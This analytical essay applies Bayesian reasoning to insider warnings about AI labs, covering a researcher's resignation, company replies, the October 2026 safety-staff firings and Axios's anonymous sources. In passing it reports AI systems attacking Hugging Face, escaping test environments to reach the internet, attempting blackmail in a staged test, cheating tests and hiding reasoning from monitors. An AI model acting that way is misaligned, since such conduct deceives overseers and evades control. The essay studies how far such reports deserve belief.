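The timing is the best evidence of his sincerity. An opportunist who wanted both fame and money could have waited until early November, collected the shares and then posted the same seven messages. Such a person would have had a selfish reason to hurry only if he expected public interest to fade within two months. That is possible, since the Hugging Face attack was in the news, but he would also have had to value the extra attention more than the shares.

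Critics have disputed how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. paddo cites a report that he joined in July and notes that some critics put his stay at six weeks. The length of his stay affects both how much he gave up by leaving and how much he could have learned there. If he stayed only six weeks, he would have had to work another four and a half months to get the shares, and giving up a more distant reward is a weaker signal.

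Coxon said that the money barely affected his decision. Giving it up can still be a strong signal in Spence's model, where what matters is how painful the loss would be for an impostor. The signal works better if sincere people find the loss easy to bear and opportunists don't.

He also had in mind the suspicion that talk of doom makes AI companies look powerful and raises their value. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. This is a good answer about Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, so anyone who believed the theory could say that he stood to gain from inflating OpenAI's value. Forlini thinks the lost shares protect him from the charge of profiting while preaching, but that defense also covers only Anthropic. The more natural reading is that he was damaging his own investment, because he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's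 lives and suggested a ban that would stop it from improving its products.

On 9 November the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up the OpenAI shares. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money and would donate it if he thought that would change anything. He has not disclosed what the stake is worth. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)).

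The promise is weaker evidence than the resignation. Coxon made it under public pressure, and OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, so he may not have to pay for some time. Until then, he mainly risks embarrassment if he breaks the promise. The Stanford answer hurt his image, but it arguably makes the September decision more informative, because he openly likes money and still left two months before he would have received a great deal of it.

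### The replies from Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton, then also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

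These replies strongly support the claim that many people building AI fear it. They don't establish that the fear is justified, and The Next Web rightly points out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement. The timing also differs. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, around 2030, while Hubinger's ten-year estimate runs to 2036. Someone could put the risk over ten years above 10% and still think the risk by 2030 is very small. Others in the field put the chance of extinction close to zero because they don't expect AI to develop in the way Coxon describes.

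The sentence "it could kill us all" resembles the top message in the cheap-talk model. It fits both Hubinger's 10% and the 70% that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave for a future without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. It also fits the 5% that, according to Nolan, the typical machine-learning researcher gave in a 2022 survey for extinction or a similarly severe outcome. People who want very different policies can all agree with it.

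Hubinger and Coxon both think AI is dangerous, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, so the resignation doesn't distinguish people who hold that belief from people who don't. It shows that Coxon rejected, at some personal sacrifice, the argument that careful people should build the technology before careless ones do. That is a judgement about strategy, and his former colleagues reached the opposite one with the same information.

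Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the interview, which Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes, he also said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and had been criticising the industry, not Anthropic. Coxon's thread partly supports this. He said that Anthropic understood the stakes better than OpenAI did, but he opened the thread by saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei declined to give a single probability of disaster because he thought it depended on choices the industry had yet to make.

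paddo's verdict is that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The first half is mostly right about the interview, because Amodei could agree that AI was dangerous without accepting Coxon's ban. He had just published an essay that called for a slower pace but ruled out a halt to training. The second half is too harsh. The essay also proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies (Mint's *'World has to work together...'*), and a company that actually does this risks having them find something embarrassing. A listener should give more weight to that commitment than to the interview, and more again once the evaluators have started work.

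### Gains that offset the cost

To judge how much someone sacrifices by speaking, a listener should subtract what the speaker gains. The most obvious gain is attention, which can lead to book contracts, paid talks and political influence. Coxon received an enormous amount of it, but a listener should count only what he expected. Earlier resignations had reached far smaller audiences, and he told AFP that he was very surprised. He did expect some attention, though. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had arranged the coverage in advance. Sincere people with a message do this too, so it is poor evidence of insincerity.

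A new job can also repay part of the loss. An opportunist who would gain $1.5 million from fame would not speak if it meant losing $2 million in shares, but would if a new employer made up $1 million of that loss. The listener should also consider wealth held elsewhere, since losing one set of shares hurts less when another remains. Coxon had his OpenAI shares, whereas the shares Kokotajlo risked were most of what his family owned.

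A person who was unhappy at work, or who expected to be fired, gives up little by resigning, and someone whose friends admire resignations gains their respect. Leaving is also a smaller sacrifice if the speaker can reverse it. Coxon said at Stanford that he wasn't sure leaving had been right and that he might go back to an AI company. Outsiders can't measure most of this, but they can ask the speaker about job offers, other shares and plans to return.

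Even when a speaker gains nothing to offset a sacrifice, the sacrifice is evidence only of what the speaker believed. Blake Lemoine lost his job at Google after insisting that LaMDA was a person, and few people doubted that he meant it. A sacrifice may also make a speaker less willing to reconsider, because admitting a mistake would mean admitting that the loss was for nothing.

A sacrifice is also weaker evidence for claims the speaker makes afterward. In November Coxon told AFP that Anthropic planned to begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as early as 2027. He had given up his shares two months before, and he can now gain an audience by repeating or extending his warnings, with little further sacrifice. The claim about 2027 is more specific than anything in his thread, however, and could be checked against Anthropic's internal plans. A listener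 should ask whether Coxon saw those plans before he left or inferred them from the company's public statements.

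## Motives, and how to read the employer's reply

To weigh what a speaker gains against what they give up, a listener has to guess why they are speaking. Critics guess at the motives of insiders, and insiders guess at the motives of companies. Even a correct guess doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### Why insiders speak

People usually suspect grievance as the motive first, especially if the company has fired or overruled the speaker. Dates can test this. If the speaker made the same complaint before the quarrel, the quarrel did not produce it, though it may have made the wording harsher.

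Rivalry is harder to test. Someone who moves to a competitor gains if the old employer looks reckless. Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) reported that Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had left for Anthropic that year, and that Ilya Sutskever had founded his own company. Leike's complaint about OpenAI's safety culture suited Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company. But someone who sincerely thought OpenAI neglected safety would also look for an employer that seemed to take it more seriously, so the move is weak evidence about his sincerity. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would also benefit from public doubts about OpenAI, although he had expressed none.

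Critics also blame ideology. In August 2024 Fortune (2024) described people who linked fears of extinction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They thought those fears would lead to laws that stifled innovation, and gave SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, as an example. Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". Neither attack on motives helped legislators work out what the bill would do. Sincere believers seldom invent test results, but they may notice and report mainly the ones that support their beliefs. Dramatic claims get more publicity, so a listener who suspects an insider of seeking publicity should check the most dramatic detail first.

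### Motive in law and in belief

The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers regardless of motive, as its preamble makes explicit. A worker who reports a breach to hurt a hated manager gets the same protection as one who acts from conscience, provided both had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. The public benefits from learning about a breach whatever the worker's motive, and the rule keeps employers from turning each case into an inquiry into the worker's character. To discourage false reports, the directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make them.

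Anyone deciding whether to believe an accusation has to consider the accuser's motive, because motive affects how often people make false accusations. Suppose two employees would each report a real breach 60% of the time. If there were no breach, the employee without a grudge would still allege one 5% of the time, and the bitter employee would do so 20% of the time. If the listener initially thinks a breach is 10% likely, an accusation from the first employee raises that probability to 57%, while one from the second raises it only to 25%.

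Motive matters much less if a bitter employee hands over a genuine test log, because the scores in it don't depend on why the employee shared it. The employee may still have chosen the worst log out of fifty, so the listener should ask for the others.

### Is alarm a form of marketing?

Companies have motives too. A reputation for powerful models can raise the share price and attract engineers, and warnings may encourage rules that only large companies can afford. The same interests give a company reason to hide an accident, which could lower the share price, bring stricter rules and put off recruits.

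Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei of exaggerating AI's risks to help Anthropic's business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He replied that outsiders could already verify some of what he said and that the rest would depend on the future. The general argument has four premises:

1. To call an AI system dangerous is to call it powerful.
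2. Investors, customers and recruits reward companies whose systems seem powerful.
3. The speaker shares in the reward.
4. The speaker would give the warning for the sake of the reward even if it were false.

If all four hold, a warning should not change anyone's mind. The first is plausible for a claim that a model can break into any computer, but it fails for a claim that the company cut its tests short or can't monitor its model, because such a claim describes a worse product.

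There is some support for the second. The State of AI, a little-known website, argued that Anthropic had for years been able to talk about extinction with unusually little downside, and had used the subject to stand out from competitors. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). But his remark supports the view that safe models sell, not that frightening ones do. Investors may also punish caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that analysts could judge Anthropic too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot.

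The third premise holds for executives and for employees with shares, but not for Coxon's warning about Anthropic, since he left before he owned any shares.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim, which has the least evidence behind it, because many people who would profit from a false statement still wouldn't make one. Suppose a company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. If the danger had a 10% probability of being real before the warning, it has about a 14% probability afterward. The warning would provide no evidence only if the company were equally likely to issue it in both cases.

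Some alarming claims have plainly hurt the company concerned. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack laid the groundwork for a national panic about AI safety. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", and the company began to look for the source. OpenAI may have been protecting a design more than its reputation, but it clearly did not want the story out, even though the marketing theory would count it as free advertising. The marketing argument is stronger against an executive's general remarks about future power than against a particular report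 of failure.

### Five kinds of company reply

Suppose an insider alleges that a company overrode a failed safety test, and a listener thinks the allegation is equally likely to be true or false. The table gives invented probabilities for five replies the company might make. An admission against interest is a statement that damages the person or company making it.

| Reply | Chance if the allegation is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the allegation after the reply |
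|---|---|---|---|
| Specific denial | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| General denial | 40% | 35% | 53% |
| Refusal on privacy or legal grounds | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Partial confirmation | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Admission against interest | 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

Microsoft specifically denied using any OpenAI model in its tests in India. Records or a former employee could expose such a denial if it were false, so a guilty company has reason to avoid making one. A company's statement that it is proud of its safety record tells readers less, because honest and dishonest companies alike can say it.

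Lawyers tend to advise companies not to comment on a dismissal, whoever is in the right. In such a case the 30% and 20% would be closer together, and a refusal to comment would be almost no evidence that the company is hiding something.

Companies often confirm what they expect others to prove, so the listener should note which parts of a claim they have confirmed. In May 2024, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's exit documents had threatened people's equity. This was believable because it was against his interest, but his claim in the same post that he hadn't known about it served his interest and needed separate support.

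A precise denial may also answer a different charge from the one made. When people complained about OpenAI's threat to vested equity, the company said it had never cancelled any.

### Statements that investors can sue over

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a prospectus. Under US securities law, investors can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, and the directors and the officers who sign it can be personally liable. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus therefore carries more legal risk for its executives than an interview does.

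In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also wrote that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. In SpaceX's filing, they fill 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

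One objection is that such lists are standard text that lawyers include to protect the company. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The law encourages this, because investors are far more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one it disclosed that never happened.

Suppose lawyers would list a serious risk 99% of the time and a negligible one 70% of the time. If a risk initially has a 10% probability of being serious, finding it on the list raises that to about 14%, while finding it missing would lower it to below 1%. With these figures, an omission would be much more informative than an entry.

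The objection is weaker for passages that would make no sense in another company's prospectus. Anthropic described an incident in September 2025 in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated its Claude Code tool to try to infiltrate about 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. It had already made this incident public. The company also wrote that AI's part in its own research could let models advance beyond its ability to evaluate them. This partly supports what Coxon told AFP in November, that Anthropic plans for AI systems to build their successors, but not the year he gave, 2027. Writing "could" also carries a legal risk if the event has already happened, since US courts have let investors sue companies over such wording.

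### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The case drew lawmakers' attention (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

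On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they denied being the source of The Information's story, which they said had undermined their work. They believed their dealings with outsiders had been within the scope of their jobs. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from what he shared, and that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

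Each also described the reason OpenAI had given. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his post). Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she had opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

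OpenAI answered the next day. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes its statement, which described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied acting because the three had raised safety concerns, and said it generally kept employment matters private. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI thus issued a general denial and cited privacy, while still making a damaging accusation.

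The Wall Street Journal later reported that, before the dismissals, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. According to the Journal, OpenAI's security staff asked them in September to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

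Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three said they had never shared any outside the company. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. In Wang's case, she said the company had no problem with the access itself. Both of her statements are partial confirmations. The one about Signal makes it likely that contact with outsiders was at least part of the reason for the firings, as Korbak and Balesni had said. The one about Wang leaves the public unable to identify any charge against Wang.

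Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI gave him no reason except his communication with METR, but he and Balesni later told the Journal that the company's leaders had cited disappearing messages. The accounts are compatible, since Greenblatt was working for METR, but the letter had not mentioned Signal or the phones. Its carefully worded claim that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies also allows that he may have broken an unclear rule without meaning to.

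OpenAI has a reasonable case. Somebody had apparently told a reporter about Astra's design, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a person accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms. Anthropic's own agreement with METR keeps model designs off limits. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of dissent. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post Korbak wrote before the firings, saying that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

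The three can point out that their work required close contact with outsiders while the rules were still changing, and that OpenAI gave them no written reasons. Korbak had also argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The three are inferring that motive, although they know what their managers told them.

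All three were outspoken, but that is weak evidence of the company's motive. A company that wanted to silence critics would choose people like them, but an honest search for someone who had leaked a monitoring problem would also start with the people who talked most about monitoring. After the Journal's report, Balesni himself raised another possibility, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

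The letter also predicted that OpenAI might use the firings to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, since it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised, and all three researchers objected to the terms. This supports the fear of narrower access, but it is weak evidence about why OpenAI fired the researchers.

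### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team for controlling smarter-than-human AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that he was an ally of Sutskever, who had helped to briefly remove Altman the previous November, so company politics was another possible motive. Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked.

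Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithms from espionage, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said the company gave him an official warning for sharing it, and questioned him about his views on safety and security before firing him. As for the leak, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

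If his account is accurate, it is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything Korbak, Balesni and Wang have described, because he says OpenAI explicitly punished him for going to the board. He also says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for sharing a document, so he could describe it and let others judge whether sharing it was serious. The three researchers could answer only the charges they had heard or guessed.

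In thezvi's view, being specific made OpenAI look worse in 2024. If so, the company had reason to be vaguer in 2026, whether or not it had good grounds. But OpenAI has not always kept quiet about staff. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said in February 2026 that it had fired a safety executive for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Its appeal to privacy in October therefore deserves a little less weight than it would from a company that never discussed dismissals.

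Aschenbrenner's case makes retaliation in 2026 somewhat more plausible, but only to the extent that his account of it is true, which is still disputed.

### What would decide the dispute

OpenAI has not published the rule it says the three broke, the information it says they mishandled, the dates, or its investigation's findings. The three have not published their messages with Greenblatt, some of which may no longer exist, or the proposal on readable reasoning that Balesni shared with him. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and written authorisation would help his case a great deal. In Wang's case, the email system's records could show whether she opened one message or many, and her requests to the IT department should be dated.

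These documents would show whether the three broke a rule, but a company can use a real violation as an excuse. To test for that, an investigator would need to know whether other employees had used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, and what managers had written about the three before The Information's story appeared.

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded from the case that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A court could order OpenAI to produce the records, or the board could ask an independent lawyer to read them, which wouldn't require publishing any model designs. The three could also give OpenAI written permission to release its findings about them. If the company still refused, privacy would no longer explain its silence, though the need to keep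 its designs secret might.

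## When several sources count as more than one

When a company keeps its documents private, as OpenAI has since the October dismissals, people tend to judge a claim by how many insiders make it, since two dozen unnamed engineers seem less likely to be mistaken than one. How much the number adds depends on how the engineers found out. Their accounts can come close to proof if each made a separate observation, but if they all read the same internal message, their accounts are worth little more than one reader's.

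### Counting observations instead of people

Two sources are independent if their mistakes have separate causes. More exactly, when a claim C is true, learning that one source has made it does not change the chance that the other will:

P(S₁ and S₂ if C is true) = P(S₁ if C is true) × P(S₂ if C is true)

The same has to hold when C is false. A listener using Bayes' rule may then multiply the two likelihood ratios.

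Suppose 24 people each make a statement that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If we treat the statements as independent and multiply their ratios, the combined ratio is about 17,000, which raises the claim's probability from 10% to above 99.9%. But suppose three of the 24 each saw something and the others heard about it from them. Then we have only three ratios to multiply, the combined ratio is about 3.4, and the probability rises to only 27%.

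| Separate observations behind the 24 sources | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27% |
| 6 | 11 | 56% |
| 12 | 130 | 94% |
| 24 | 17,000 | 99.9% |

The possibility of a shared mistake also limits how much evidence the sources can provide together. If there is a 5% chance that everyone in an office would make the claim even though it was false, the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. A claim that started at 10% probability can't rise above 69%, even if another hundred colleagues repeat it.

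Colleagues can easily share the same mistakes because they read the same test results, sit in the same meetings and use the same chat channels. An evaluator's guess on Monday can reach three teams by Friday, and an employee who hears it from a friend on each team may think three people have confirmed it.

Sources may also share an outlook. If senior staff at Anthropic worry more, as Samuel Marks wrote, that may be because they see more evidence or because they have spent longer among people who think alike. Some of the worry also predates the models. According to Fortune, the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. If someone was worried before a model existed, their worry is poor evidence about that model.

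Extra sources can still help when they all rely on the same observation. If 24 people say they have read the same test report, it almost certainly exists, but their number isn't evidence that the evaluators ran the test properly.

### The Pentagon's UFO interviews

The US Defense Department has had to deal with many insiders describing secret technology. Its All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates UFO reports. For its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), AARO interviewed about 30 people who claimed to know of hidden government work on alien technology or of UFOs disrupting nuclear sites. The main story was that the government and its contractors had as many as 12 alien spacecraft.

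Some of the 30 had spoken to Congress, which led to their referral to AARO. They suggested others, and AARO sought out more people whose accounts overlapped with the story. A group assembled like this will tend to agree whether or not the story is true.

According to AARO, none of them had first-hand knowledge of the programmes they described, though at least one claimed to have seen a captured craft. Many had named real secret programmes but misunderstood what they were for. One said a former officer had told him about touching an alien spacecraft. AARO found the officer, who denied it and did not remember the conversation. His only explanation was that he had once touched an F-117 stealth fighter. Another interviewee had heard talk of "aliens" at a materials test, and AARO discovered that a test unit at that base had an alien-sounding nickname.

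AARO traced most of the modern claims to a small group of people who had worked together on UFO projects since at least 2009. Several had ties to a programme that the Defense Intelligence Agency cancelled in 2012. Its supporters then proposed a replacement, code-named KONA BLUE, to study the alien craft they assumed the government was hiding, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected it. Years later, interviewees told AARO that KONA BLUE was a secret programme for covering up alien remains, so a proposal based on the belief in a cover-up was being used as evidence of one.

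AARO called this circular reporting, meaning that seemingly independent reports share one origin. Official documents can make the shared origin harder to spot. In 2021 members of the same group got alien technology added to the remit of an existing intelligence programme. The programme never recovered anything and has since closed, but an honest official who saw the new remit could have reported that the government had a programme for studying alien craft.

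AARO assumed that its interviewees were sincere, but not that they had interpreted events correctly. It is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the department accused of the cover-up. The Debrief, a news site that covers UFOs, complained that AARO had summarised flawed government investigations instead of writing the detailed history of UFOs that Congress had ordered. AARO left some claims open, including accounts from former Air Force members who had served around nuclear missile sites. Even a reader who distrusts its conclusions has reason to count 30 people who partly recruited one another as far fewer than 30 independent witnesses.

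### How many false alarms to expect

Even independent warnings may be no more than a large workforce would produce by mistake. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of raising a mistaken alarm in public. The chance that none does is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. At least one mistaken alarm therefore occurs in about 95% of years, and the average is three per year.

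| Mistaken alarms in one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 95% |
| At least 4 | 35% |
| At least 6 | 8% |
| At least 8 | 1.2% |
| At least 10 | 0.1% |

Eight alarms in a year would therefore be hard to explain as ordinary error if people make their mistakes independently. But a frightening public event can make everyone more likely to raise a mistaken alarm. If it triples each person's chance of doing so, the chance of eight or more mistaken alarms in a year is about two in three. Alarms raised before such an event are better evidence than the same number raised after it.

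Where the alarms come from can be more informative than how many there are. If the 30 evaluators on a team err independently, the team should have two mistaken alarms in the same year about once in 2,300 years. That figure applies only if the listener chose the team in advance, for example because it tested the model. Among 100 such teams, at least one will have two mistaken alarms in about 4% of years.

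Sources are stronger evidence when they also agree on a detail. Suppose a company runs 50 tests and two evaluators wrongly report a failure. If each picks a test at random, they will name the same one only 2% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Richard Price's lottery example, and it works only if neither evaluator has heard the other's account.

By June 2025 Axios had counted at least 10 people who had left leading AI companies over safety fears, as Holod's *СМИ* (2025) reported in Russian. At the invented rate of 0.1% a year, a single company of 3,000 people would produce 10 mistaken alarms in a little over three years, so 10 across several companies is not surprising. But people give up more by resigning than by posting a warning, so mistaken resignations may be rarer than mistaken posts. Nobody has measured either rate, partly because outsiders can't tell which warnings were mistaken.

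### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

Mills's Axios report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI cited more than two dozen sources. She described them as familiar with the companies' internal debates, and some worked outside the companies. They were in a position to know what employees were arguing about, but she did not report how many had used the models or seen test results.

The sources told Mills that unreleased systems were far more powerful than the public ones and had become "difficult, if not impossible" to control in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced systems sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Mills gave no scores or transcripts from those tests and did not identify the models.

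Outsiders already had good evidence for some of this. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. Their verification supports the claim about power without relying on anyone at Anthropic, but it is not evidence about safety.

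Bad behaviour in tests was public too. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, systems at Anthropic and Meta had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Anthropic's 2025 report on its Opus 4 model described attempts to blackmail an engineer in a staged test. By 3 September 2026, New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had cited agents "scheming on how to cheat tests". Mills's sources therefore added little to the case that advanced models sometimes cheat and deceive.

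The new and most serious claims were that the latest models disguised their reasoning and that controlling them might be impossible. The number of sources adds the least support to these claims, because the sources may all be describing the same few tests. A rough way to score the claims is to treat the staff of each of the two companies as a single witness. If each witness gets a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 9, and a claim that started at 10% rises to 50%. Even 50% may be too high, since people move between the companies and follow the same news.

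Several employees told Mills that their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit first. The first claim is a judgement and the second a forecast, and Mills tied neither to a particular decision. The companies' recent conduct is mixed evidence for these claims. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report. If that model met the new safety requirements, its release doesn't show that OpenAI put profit first, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

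Mills reported that many employees doubted the newest models were safe to release, and that some insiders thought the problem could be fixed while others wanted to stop training new models. Her sources were familiar with this debate, so they are good evidence that it exists, but they are weaker evidence that many employees had doubts. At two companies of 3,000 people each, a reporter could find 60 worried employees even if only 1% were worried. Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly proposed a limit on the most powerful systems until developers could control them reliably. His proposal confirms that the worry reached the top of the company, but it doesn't show how widely employees shared it.

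OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed taking precautions, which reflect well on a company, but in the replies Mills printed, neither company confirmed or denied that it had a model it could not control. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and it had already written on 18 November about pausing some training and delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic told her that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

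Other outlets then repeated the story. Daily Sabah and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* give nearly identical accounts, both based entirely on Axios. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* presents its headline as a quotation from employees, although Mills had only paraphrased what some insiders thought. Newspapers would have repeated her report whether or not it was accurate, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Exame and Infobae were more useful because they added what OpenAI had published.

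### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also made no claim about any unreleased model.

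The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, when the list had 1,134 signatures. Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of them, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Some 267 people signed anonymously. Infobae later reported 1,386 signatures.

With this many signatures, counting each one as independent evidence can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an employee were only 1% more likely to sign if the company had a dangerous unreleased model than if it did not. Multiplying 1,386 ratios of 1.01 gives nearly a million, yet a letter that mentions no such model can't prove that one exists. The calculation leaves out everyone who declined to sign, and it assumes that people who work together and follow their leaders decided independently.

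Signing also carried little risk for many employees. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the first to sign. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Two non-profits organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies once it was public, Notebookcheck reported. From then on, their employees could sign without contradicting their employer. The anonymous signers may still have seen some risk, or may have wanted privacy.

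Signing also required no knowledge of an unreleased model, and the signers include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer. Seventy signers left comments, and a few of these are worth more than hundreds of bare signatures because the writers described their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. He was in a position to see this. But Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the attack on Hugging Face, which anyone could read about.

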